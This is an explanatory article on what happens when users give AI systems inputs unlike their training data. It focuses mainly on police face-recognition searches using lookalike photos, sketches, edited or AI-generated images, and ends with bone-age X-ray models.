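# Out-of-distribution inputs supplied by users to AI systems built for other inputs

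## What does it mean for an input to be outside what a system was built for?

A machine learning system learns from examples, and its developers can vouch for it only on inputs that resemble those examples. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when the training examples include none or almost none of its kind. Some of these inputs arrive by accident, as when fog covers a road camera. Others come from the operator, the person or organisation that chooses the input, runs the system and acts on the result. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Unless someone has added a way to reject them, the classifier will label each selfie as a dish.

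### One search, four pictures

Suppose a detective wants a name for a suspect. Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of identified faces (the gallery) and returns the most similar ones. The detective might submit a passport-style photo of the suspect, a blurred still from a shop camera, a pencil sketch based on a witness's description, or a clear photo of somebody else who resembles the suspect. Police have tried stills, sketches and lookalikes in real cases. There are three separate questions about each picture: whether it is unlike the training data, whether the software's answer is likely to be wrong, and whether the picture carries any evidence about the suspect. The answers differ among the four pictures.

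| Probe image | Unlike the training data? | Answer likely to be wrong? | Evidence about the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport-style photo | No | No, if the suspect is in the gallery | Yes |
| Blurred camera still | Somewhat | More often as the blur grows | Some |
| Pencil sketch | Yes | Yes | Only what the witness remembered and the artist drew |
| Clear photo of a lookalike | No | Not about the person in the photo | None |

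The lookalike's photo is a harder case because it is an ordinary input for a face matcher, a sharp picture of a real human face. If the lookalike is in the gallery, the matcher may correctly put that person's name at the top of the list. But the detective wanted to identify the suspect, and the photo's only link to the suspect is the detective's opinion that the two people look alike, which the search can neither confirm nor correct. A better matcher would only find the wrong person more reliably. The photo is an irrelevant input, meaning that it may be a normal input for the model but carries no evidence about who the suspect is.

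The other two questions come apart as well. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write Ω(x) for the correct answer to an input x and f(x) for the model's answer, and define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

This set overlaps only partly with the set of inputs that come from the training distribution, because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. They illustrate this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original test images, and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as they brightened the images in three steps. After the first step, the images already differ from the training set but the classifier still gets most of them right, so it is not obvious how bright an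 image must be to fall outside what the classifier was built for.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor should be judged by the errors it catches and that an input's familiarity is only a proxy. That seems right, but using Ω assumes that everyone agrees on the question, and the detective who searches with a lookalike's photo has changed the question. That search can fall within the training distribution and the model's scope and still be worthless to the investigation.

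### Leaving the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which developers drew its training examples. Mathematically, it is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and their correct answers, or labels, Y. Most models are built on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that future inputs will come from the same distribution. Researchers recognise two main ways this assumption can fail.

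Under covariate shift the appearance of the inputs changes while the correct answers stay the same:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x)

An input can look different from the training data while its correct label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of going from handwritten characters to typed ones, or from photographs to cartoons. A blurred image of a suspect is another example if the face recognition system was trained mostly on sharp images, because the correct name is the same as for the suspect's passport photo.

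Under semantic shift no correct label is available. The set of labels in training and the set that the new inputs call for have nothing in common:

Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that someone asks to label an airplane. Both of its possible answers are wrong. A face search for someone who is not in the gallery is only loosely similar, because an operator can add a face to the gallery without retraining anything.

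Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift alone makes an input out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues mostly agree but make an exception for high-risk work such as classifying medical images, where a cautious developer may want predictions only on inputs exactly like the training data. Whether a blurred picture counts as out-of-distribution can therefore depend on what the system is used for.

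Near and far describe how much an out-of-distribution input resembles the training data. For a face matcher, a pencil sketch of a face is near and a photograph of a car is far. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) points out that near inputs are harder to detect because they share so much with legitimate ones. Usage varies, though. *COOkeD* reserves "near" for new classes in a familiar visual style and calls an input "far" when the style changes too. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) found "out-of-distribution" itself ambiguous enough to distinguish four meanings. They worry that people will believe they have made general progress on such data when their progress is limited to certain cases.

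### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Given an image, the network computes one raw score for each label, known as a logit and written z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_K for K labels. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. The model's answer is the label with the largest p_k, and that p_k, the probability the model assigns to its answer, is used as its confidence. The confidence may not match how often the model is right.

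Suppose a cat-dog classifier gives an image a score of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Then exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%. Scores of −6 and −9 would produce the same 95%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Whatever the picture shows, the formula divides a total probability of 1 between cat and dog, leaving none for "neither". Li and colleagues note that even an airplane may get a confident answer if it has features that happen to separate cats from dogs.

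### How a face matcher arrives at a name

A face matcher does not need a fixed list of people. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, describes the steps in the service card for its Rekognition face matching (October 2024). The software finds the face in the image, crops it, turns it upright, converts the crop into a vector (a list of numbers), and compares that vector with those of other faces. The developers want two pictures of the same face to get a high score and pictures of different people to get a low one, whatever the lighting, pose or expression.

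The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two vectors x and y,

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions in which the vectors point. With two numbers per face in place of the several hundred that real systems use, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a camera surveillance system, uses 512 numbers per face and reports a match when S exceeds 0.35, a threshold its designers set by experiment.

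To search a gallery, face recognition software computes the similarity between the probe image and every enrolled identity and takes the highest score. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes a procedure that returns the identity with that score if the score clears a threshold, and "not recognized" otherwise. Only the threshold prevents this procedure from returning a name for an unsuitable probe, and many investigative searches don't use one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) labels searches with a threshold above zero "identification" and searches with a threshold of zero "investigation". Without a threshold, a sketch or a photo of someone who isn't enrolled still produces candidates for somebody to review.

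A threshold chosen for one product does not carry over to another. Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100, and AWS suggests thresholds such as 95 for checking identities and 80 for sorting photo collections. The score is not a probability, although Amazon's own pages are unclear about this. The service card uses the term similarity, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* product page describes measuring "the likelihood that faces in two images are of the same person", and AWS's developer documentation describes the similarity threshold as a "minimum confidence level".

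The service card cites a test by the laboratory iBeta on high-quality, well-lit images. In the demographic group with the worst result, 99.99988% of pairs showing different people scored below a threshold of 95, so about 1.2 pairs in a million scored above it. If that rate held in a search of a million strangers, about one of them would score above the threshold on average. When the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, every match is wrong, even one that scores 99. The chance that a match is correct depends on who is in the gallery and how many people it contains, and the two face vectors being compared contain no information about either.

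### Attacks, drift and bad photographs

An adversarial attack is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, typically through changes too small for a person to notice. Guérin and colleagues distinguish attacks from covariate shift by their malicious intent. The detective with a sketch has no such intent and wants the right answer. But intent isn't visible in the file. An investigator who blends two faces into one probe, hoping to improve a search, produces much the same image as a fraudster who blends two faces to get a passport that both people can use.

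Drift is a gradual change in incoming data, such as one caused by new cameras or an ageing patient population. AWS advises customers to retest Rekognition periodically for this reason. Retesting can reveal a slow decline in performance across thousands of inputs, but it will probably miss a single unusual input that an operator chose as a probe.

Poor quality is easier to confuse with being out of distribution, because the blurred still is an example of both. Quality depends largely on defects that software can measure in the picture itself, and NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* project has tested algorithms on 20 such measures. These defects affect accuracy a good deal. NIST attributed the low error rates in its 2020 tests to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. Blur removes information even when the training data contained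 plenty of blurred faces, so a poor photograph can resemble the training data and still support only a weak answer.

But a picture can be free of defects and still be the wrong picture. A pencil sketch can be crisp and evenly lit, and the lookalike's portrait might pass every check. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) lists NIST's evaluations by the question each one addresses, with separate tests for "How is this photo bad?" and "Same person, or twin?"

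### When nobody outside can see the training data

All of these definitions compare an input with a training distribution. The developer of a face matcher or a cat-dog classifier can make that comparison, but outsiders usually cannot make it for a general-purpose model, which is trained on a vast mixture of material and put to many uses. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that most leading vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are either closed or open only in their parameters, so their training distributions are unavailable. Researchers sometimes have to train a model themselves to be sure that an input is new to it. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small language model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then added errors to the input.

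Publishing the training data would not always settle whether an input is out of distribution either. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that foundation models are trained in several stages, each with its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the general text from the first stage but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model then fails, it fails to follow the instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help.

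One way around the problem is to define "out-of-distribution" by the task instead of the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The user types the class names, say "cat" and "dog", and everything else counts as out-of-distribution. An image of an airplane would then be out-of-distribution even if the training data contained many airplanes.

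In practice, an operator has two imperfect substitutes, the system's intended use and the abilities that tests have shown. Intended use means the task, users and kinds of input for which the developer says it built and tested the system. The Rekognition card excludes cartoons, animated characters, nonhuman faces and faces too blurred for a human to recognise, but it does not mention a pencil sketch of a real person. It also records a moratorium on police use in criminal investigations, which puts the detective's search outside the intended use even with the passport-style photo. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust in tests because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. A good score on public photographs may therefore be a poor guide to performance on an operator's more unusual material. AWS recommends that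 customers test the service on their own content for each use.

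## What happens when police search for a face with a drawing, an edited photo or a generated image?

On 28 April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy filmed a man reportedly stealing beer. The still was badly pixelated and showed only part of his face, and detectives got no useful results when they ran it through the New York Police Department's face recognition system. One detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with clear photographs of Harrelson from the internet and picked from the results a person they believed was the man in the still. Officers eventually arrested someone for petty larceny. The detectives' unit also used a photo of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn.

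Clare Garvie, a privacy lawyer then at Georgetown University, made these searches public in 2019 after obtaining thousands of pages of police records. She also found that police across the United States had searched with blurry stills, manipulated photos and artists' sketches (Mehrotra, 2024, *Cops Used DNA to Predict a Suspect's Face*).

It is hard to say how often such searches find the right person. The NYPD counted 3,817 possible matches from face searches between October 2011 and April 2017, which led to 2,878 arrests, and it recorded five misidentifications. But it did not separate ordinary photos from lookalikes or edited images, and its count of misidentifications includes only those that someone noticed and recorded.

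### Searching with a lookalike

A search with Harrelson's photo finds people who look like Harrelson. That helps only if those people also look like the suspect, and two people who each resemble Harrelson may not resemble each other. For example, a matcher that uses two numbers per face might represent the suspect as (1, 0), the actor as (1, 1) and a third person in the gallery as (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the actor and each of the other two is 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the similarity between the suspect and the third person is 0.

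A score of 0.71 would be high for a real matcher. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) used ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, and measured an average of 0.71 between two photographs of the same person. So even if the software scored the suspect and the actor as the same man, the person at the top of the list could look nothing like the suspect.

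A suspect who resembles Harrelson is probably more likely than a random New Yorker to appear in the results, but how much more likely is unknown. The detectives had only the pixelated still to check the results against, so somebody in a list full of people with Harrelson's features was likely to look like a plausible match.

### Why a poor still finds nobody

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested how search results change as pictures of a person get worse. They generated synthetic faces, which let them degrade the same face gradually, and varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose and resolution. In each run they filled a gallery with 167 faces and searched it with 167 probe images, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people who weren't. They repeated this 256 times with ArcFace, and the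 software returned every gallery face that cleared a fixed threshold. They switched off the setting that stops the software when it cannot find a face, so it processed every image, however poor.

As the images got worse, the software missed more of the people who were in the gallery, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common when the image was close to its original quality and became rarer as the damage increased, except with low contrast and high brightness. The highest false match rate was still about 20 times lower than the highest miss rate. Cuellar and colleagues' explanation is that a clear image gets higher similarity scores with everyone, including strangers, and damage lowers all the scores.

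This protection disappears in a search without a threshold, where a blurred image produces a list of candidates just as a sharp one does. The gallery in the experiment was also far smaller than a police database, which may hold images of millions of people.

False matches were more common for Black faces, especially those of Black women, while Asian and Black women had the most misses. As the images got worse, the gap between groups widened for misses and narrowed for false matches.

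Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless think that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images and for the worst-affected groups. Their comparison is generous to face recognition because the error rates they compare with those of fingerprint and firearm examiners come from high-quality photos, and in their own experiment the software had only 167 people to tell apart.

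False matches peak near good image quality, which is the more worrying finding for anyone who replaces a poor still with a clearer image. A lookalike's portrait or a retouched photo can get high match scores against strangers that the blurred original could not, even though it gives the detective no new information about the suspect's face.

### Sketches

When no camera has recorded a suspect, police may have only a witness. A forensic sketch depends on what the witness remembers, how well the witness can describe it, and how the artist draws it. The artist also has to draw features the witness can't recall, such as the shape of the jaw.

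By 2019, at least half a dozen US police departments permitted or encouraged face searches with sketches. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, told officers that they could search with artists' renderings and "forensic busts", which are sculpted heads. The Los Angeles County sheriff's department advised against this in its guide and asked for photographs of real people. Cognitec, a major supplier to US police, advertised that its software could identify people from sketches, and Amazon used a sketch search from Washington County, Oregon, as a "Real World Example" in a presentation about Rekognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points to software from Vigilant Solutions for turning an artist's drawing into a "proxy image" that face-matching software can handle better.

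The best-known tests are more than ten years old. In 2013, researchers at Michigan State University ran sketches through Cognitec's software against a gallery of 10,000 photos and asked for the 200 most similar faces. The right person was among the 200 for 4.1% of hand-drawn forensic sketches and 6.7% of composites, which are faces assembled from a witness's description. Picking 200 photos at random would have included the right person 2% of the time, so the software was only two or three times better than chance.

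In 2014 NIST searched a gallery of 640,000 mugshots with sketches, using algorithms from five companies. The right person was missing from the top 50 results in 73% to 82% of searches, depending on the algorithm, and NIST concluded that sketch searches "mostly fail". These results are still much better than Michigan State's. The algorithms put the right person in the top 50 in roughly one search out of four or five, while 50 random mugshots would include that person about once in 13,000 searches.

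A likely reason is that NIST's artist drew each sketch while looking at the person's photo, so NIST's test mainly measured how a matcher built for photographs handles a drawing. Michigan State's sketches had that problem plus the errors in a witness's memory. The two tests used different software and different galleries, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the unfamiliar style of a drawing matters less than the witness's memory. Developers can train a matcher on drawings, but that would not recover facial features the witness never noticed.

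Face recognition has improved greatly since then. Mehrotra notes that in NIST's 2018 tests on a database of 12 million people, 99.9% of searches identified the correct person, but those searches used high-quality photos. Also in 2018, an NYPD detective reported that the department had tried sketches and that "sketches do not work".

The newest results on sketches look far better. In *IdentiFace*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates a realistic face from a rough sketch, a written description and an extremely low-resolution picture of the suspect. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A matcher then compares the generated face, instead of the sketch, with a database. The witness sees the generated face next to the closest real one, marks any feature that looks wrong, and tries again.

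On a dataset of celebrity photos, the right person ranked first for 66% of the faces that the system generated in one attempt, and for 84% with repeated corrections. The Michigan State researchers had counted a search as successful if the right person appeared anywhere in the top 200.

But Liu and colleagues got these figures without using any witness's memory. Software drew the sketches from the true photos, and a language model wrote the descriptions from the same photos. A program stood in for the witness who asks for corrections. It undid an edit if the edit made the generated face less similar to the true one and still failed to produce a match. A real witness cannot do that, because the comparison requires the true photo.

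The right person ranked first 1.3% of the time when a comparable generator was given the description and a picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and 53% of the time when it was given the description and the sketch. Most of the identifying information came from the sketch, which was itself derived from the photo that the system was supposed to find.

Liu and colleagues also ran a trial with human volunteers, who succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts to find one of six people in a database of about 18,000 faces. Liu and colleagues let the volunteers look at the target's photo throughout, which they describe as a way to simplify recall. All four failures involved the same two targets, and the system kept returning the same wrong face for each target. In a real case, that repetition might look like confirmation. A witness who repeatedly sees one real person's face may also begin to remember it instead of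 the suspect's.

### Pasted lips and completed faces

When police have a photograph, they can edit it before the search. In presentations, NYPD detectives described several such edits. For a suspect with an open mouth, they searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted the lips from one of the results over the suspect's. They mirrored half a face to make a whole one. When a suspect's face was partly hidden, they used the clone tool in an image editor to create a left cheek and an entire chin. In another case, the suspect's eyes were turned to the side and the search found nobody. After a detective replaced them with eyes that faced the camera, the system returned a possible match.

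That last case does not establish that editing helped, because a matcher converts the whole face into a single vector and does not record which pixels came from the suspect. If a camera captured 60% of a face and a detective supplied the rest, a similarity score of 95 measures how closely the candidate matches the edited picture. The new candidate may have resembled the suspect, or only the suspect with somebody else's eyes. The detective could test this by pasting in several other pairs of eyes and checking whether the search returned the same person.

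Detectives also merged photos of two people they thought looked alike, and called the result a "virtual probe." Lab Manager's *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects* reports an experiment with a similar technique, in which averaging several pixelated images of one person helped both human volunteers and two face recognition programs match that person to a clear photo. Averaging works there because each image contains different errors around the same face, and the errors partly cancel. Photos of two people have no common face for averaging to recover.

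The NYPD and other agencies have also used 3D modelling software to turn a face towards the camera and fill in whatever the camera did not capture. The software estimates the missing parts from the visible ones and the measurements of an average face, so those parts will tend to look average even if the suspect's features are unusual.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, measured how head pose correction affects accuracy. They used a lineup test from *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), in which the software receives a photo of a person and has to find the same person among six other photos. The other five show the strangers the software rates as most similar. In the 2023 evaluation, ArcFace chose correctly 82.7% of the time and FaceNet, an older model, 73.1%. Both had scored between 95% and 99% on earlier, easier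 tests. Norman and Farid repeated the lineup test with a larger collection of 491,414 photos, mostly of celebrities, and got 89.7% for ArcFace and 76.9% for FaceNet.

They then corrected the six candidate photos before the comparison. NextFace, which rebuilds a face in three dimensions, reduced ArcFace's accuracy to 43.4% and FaceNet's to 25%. Guessing would score about 17%. CFR-GAN, which rotates the face and removes obstructions in two dimensions, reduced accuracy less, to 80.4% for ArcFace and 58.7% for FaceNet. A corrected face could look better to a person but lack details the matcher uses. NextFace sometimes warped the face when the head was turned far to the side, and CFR-GAN smoothed away distinctive skin texture.

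Norman and Farid then added CodeFormer, a program that restores detail in poor face images, after CFR-GAN. Applying this combination to every lineup also reduced accuracy, by 11.7 percentage points for ArcFace and 4.3 for FaceNet, although it corrected some lineups that had failed without it. An investigator doesn't know which searches have failed, so Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict failures and restored only the 3,470 lineups that it flagged. Of these, 221 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 190 correct answers, or 5.5% of the lineups restored. The right person was always among the six in this test, but may not be in a police gallery.

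### Can AI make a blurred face searchable?

Some processing of a poor image before a search is accepted practice. According to *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024), from the standards body ASTM International, manual processing may help with low-resolution or heavily compressed images. Brightening a dark image makes existing detail easier to use. A generative tool can also add detail that the camera never recorded, and nobody can tell from the finished picture how much was added.

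Evidence is mixed on whether enhancing a photo with AI helps face recognition. In *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, Norman and Farid (2024) examined tools that remove blur or increase resolution. They found that applying the tools indiscriminately did not improve recognition, and that the tools could leave visible and invisible traces that interfered with it.

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, which Dubai Police funded. They took two photos of each of 3,000 people and damaged one photo from each pair in seven ways, including blur, noise and repeated compression. They then repaired the damaged photo with a diffusion model prompted to preserve facial identity. They report that recognition accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%.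 If this held for real camera footage, it would be a strong argument for enhancing images before a search.

The published accuracy rates are odd for a test of 3,000 people, which could produce thousands of different values for each type of damage. Every rate, before and after repair, is a rounded multiple of 1/21 (4.8%, 9.5%, 33.3%, 52.4%, 71.4% and so on), as one would expect from 21 images of each type. If there were only 21, the narrow confidence interval that Ugail and colleagues give for the improvement, 54.1 to 56.7 percentage points, can't be right. They also damaged the photos artificially and tested a single recognition model, and they acknowledge that real forensic images usually have several defects at once. The improvement may be real, but the test needs repeating on a sample whose size is clear.

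NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an example in which enhancing a CCTV image made a search fail. A search with the original image returned the right person's mugshot, with a low score. After a generative tool sharpened and enlarged the image, the search no longer returned that mugshot. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. NIST accepts that enhancement may sometimes bring the right person into the list of candidates, but says it may also give strangers high scores. It advises extreme caution and says that anyone judging a candidate must compare the face with the original image.

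That advice is sensible, but the original may be too poor to compare reliably by eye. Often somebody enhanced it because it was already too poor to search with.

### A face predicted from DNA

In the cases so far, the police began with an image of the suspect or a witness's description. In 2017, detectives in the East Bay Regional Park District, in California, began their search for a face with DNA from the killer of Maria Jane Weidhofer, who was murdered in a Berkeley park in 1990. They sent genetic information to Parabon NanoLabs, a company that predicts a person's appearance from DNA, and received a 3D portrait of a fair-skinned man with brown hair, brown eyes and bushy eyebrows. A company artist added a short haircut, and a moustache based on a witness's description.

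Witnesses had seen a man in the park, and police had circulated a sketch of him in the 1990s, but only the moustache in the new portrait came from these sources. Parabon trained its models on the DNA and 3D face scans of more than 1,000 volunteers. According to Mehrotra, the company says it can confidently predict colouring, freckles and the general shape of a face. Outside scientists doubt that it can predict face shape, and Parabon's methods have not been peer reviewed. Ellen Greytak, Parabon's director of bioinformatics, describes the portrait as closer to a description than a likeness. She told Mehrotra that the models might predict that someone of a given sex and ancestry has wider-set eyes than average, but "there's no way you can get individual identifications from that".

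In 2020 a detective on the case asked a regional intelligence centre to run the portrait through face recognition. Parabon's terms had prohibited this since 2016, after police customers began asking about it, but Parabon says it cannot enforce them. EFF writes as though the search took place, but Mehrotra, who found the request in hacked police records, could not confirm that it did. The centre did not answer his questions, and the police department declined to comment. The centre's director said in 2021 that it runs a search whenever it receives a request, so a search is likely but not proven.

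Several other departments told Mehrotra that they would consider such a search. One cold-case detective knew the portrait wasn't perfect but saw no reason to leave any tool unused. But even a useless search can do harm, because every candidate it returns is a real person whom someone may then investigate.

Police announced in 2025 that they had identified Weidhofer's killer, as The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley murder case from 1990 solved with genetic genealogy* reports. Investigators had used the DNA to find the man's relatives through family trees, and he became a potential suspect in 2023. He killed himself in November 2024, before they interviewed him. DNA from his cigarette butts and from the victim's body tied him to the crime. Detectives had earlier investigated another man, partly because he resembled a composite of the killer, but ruled him out.

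The outcome shows that the DNA contained enough information to identify the killer through genealogy, but it doesn't settle how closely the portrait resembled him. Turning the same DNA into a face discards nearly all of that information and keeps traits that millions of people share. Face recognition then treats the rest of the portrait, including the parts the model filled in with averages, as if a camera had recorded it.

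### Sketches redrawn by ChatGPT

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used ChatGPT to turn suspect sketches into images that look like photographs, though so far only to ask the public for help. Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* describes two cases in 2025, an attempted abduction and a shooting. In each case, the department's artist interviewed the witness and drew a sketch by hand before using ChatGPT. Both pictures carried a notice that the image "does not depict a real person". Neither picture had led to an arrest when the article appeared. In *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (McFarland, 2025), the artist said the first picture had brought in a few leads and seemed to work better than a drawing.

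There is no report that Goodyear police have searched a gallery with these pictures, but McFarland lists face recognition among the ideas the department was working on.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that one virtue of a pencil sketch is that it looks uncertain. ChatGPT adds skin texture, the exact line of the lips and many other details that the witness may never have mentioned, and nothing in the finished picture distinguishes these from what the witness remembered. Phoenix New Times noticed that the man in the first picture looked a good deal like the sketch artist, or at least like an AI-generated action figure of the artist that the department had posted a day earlier. That may be coincidence, or ChatGPT may readily default to a stock face with a moustache.

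The conversion would solve the smaller problem that sketches pose for a matcher, because the input would no longer look like a drawing. A check for unfamiliar images would therefore be less likely to catch it. The larger problem would remain, because the conversion wouldn't correct errors in the witness's memory.

### Removing a mask with AI

In January 2026 a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota. Social media users asked Grok, an AI system made by xAI, to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. Grok generated a complete face, and somebody ran it through a reverse image search. Cooper and Farid recount that this led many people to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Members of the public did this, but police could take the same two steps with the same tools.

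Farid told the broadcaster NPR that AI cannot identify someone when more than half of the face is concealed. The newsletter article *Computer, Enhance* quotes this remark in explaining the difference between sharpening detail and inventing it. Cooper and Farid then tested the idea on a larger scale.

The researchers started with 400 photos of different people, half women and half men, divided equally among Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces. They cut away everything below the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to return the full face. They tested Grok on only 80 of the photos because it had no programming interface for editing images. They used ArcFace to compare each reconstruction with the original. For reference, they also compared 100 pairs of photos that showed the same person on different occasions, and pairs of photos of different people of the same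 gender and race.

| Images compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photos of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Photos of two different people | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Original and Gemini reconstruction | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Original and Grok reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Original and ChatGPT reconstruction | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The results for all three tools fell between those for the two reference groups. The tools had an advantage because each reconstruction shared its pose, lighting and upper half with the original, whereas the photos in the same-person pairs came from different occasions. But cutting the photo in half removes the clues a real mask can give about the shape of the face under it.

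Cooper and Farid therefore ran a second test with real masks. They collected photos of 91 US senators wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. Senators are a favourable case, since the tools' training data may include many photos of them.

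When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the similarity between the generated face and the portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. An operator who generates several faces and searches with the most convincing one can't know where in that range it falls. The two tools' scores for the same senators were also only weakly correlated, with a squared correlation of 0.18.

To see what these scores would mean in a search, Cooper and Farid set thresholds according to how often two different people would wrongly match. They assumed that the scores for different people follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threshold is then

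t = μ + zσ

where z depends on the false match rate that the operator will accept. For one in a million z is about 4.75, so the threshold is roughly 0.04 + 4.75 × 0.08 = 0.42. The average unmasked senator falls just short of that, and about half of them fail to match their own portraits. The ranges below cover ArcFace and a newer model, AdaFace, which Cooper and Farid used as a check.

| Accepted false match rate | Unmasked senators who fail to match | Ordinary same-person photos that fail to match |
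|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6–8% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14–17% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23–29% | At most 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 34–41% | At most 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 45–52% | At most 0.005% |

At the top row's false match rate of 1 in 100, a search of a gallery of a million strangers would return about 10,000 wrong names. At the strictest threshold, the search would return about one wrong name, but it would miss the right one roughly half the time.

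Cooper and Farid conclude that unmasking is unsuitable for identification, which seems right for a search that begins with an unknown person. Still, about half of the unmasked senators matched at one in a million, far more than the generated features alone could achieve. The matches presumably depended mostly on the eyes, brows and forehead, which were real. The experiment did not include a search with the original masked photo. Cooper and Farid set aside matchers designed for masked faces because these compare a face with known references, but a police gallery consists of known references. If such a matcher does as well using only the visible half of the face, generating the other half adds risk and no benefit.

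The size of that risk is also uncertain. Cooper and Farid derived their false match rates from pairs of real photographs and compared each unmasked face only with the person it was supposed to show. They did not measure how often a generated face matches a stranger, as happened to Grove. If image generators tend to fill gaps with common features, the true rate could be higher than the rate used in the table.

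An invented face can also mislead people into doubting an arrest. After the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025, an AI-enhanced version of a grainy surveillance photo circulated online. When police arrested a suspect, some people doubted that he was the right man because his mugshot did not look like the enhanced picture.

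## What happens when tools for medicine, speech and text are given the wrong kind of input?

Doctors estimate a child's "bone age", or how far the skeleton has matured, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of typical images. Software can do the same. Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, gave unsuitable images, some from radiology and some not, to a publicly available model trained on 12,612 X-rays of children's hands. Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, report that the model gave no warning when it processed X-rays of shoulders and chests, and returned completely wrong bone ages.

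Researchers ran this as a test, so no child's treatment depended on the results. The model can only output an age, so it cannot indicate that the picture contains no hand.

Martin and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, because their team includes the maker of BoneXpert, a bone-age product that more than 200 hospitals were using by 2022. BoneXpert outlines the bones of the hand one at a time and discards any that look abnormal or whose estimated age differs too much from that of the others. It rejects the image if fewer than 8 of the 21 tubular bones remain. This rule rejected 59 of 14,036 hand X-rays from clinical practice, or 0.4%.

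Hospital staff can easily avoid sending a shoulder X-ray to a bone-age program. Martin and colleagues are more concerned about images that look acceptable, such as a hand X-ray with inverted greys, two hands, or missing fingers, because users can't be expected to know how the software handles these. A University of Maryland group found a similar weakness in another bone-age model, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). The model did well on X-rays from outside its training data but gave inconsistent ages when the researchers applied simple transformations to them, and some of the errors were large enough to matter clinically.

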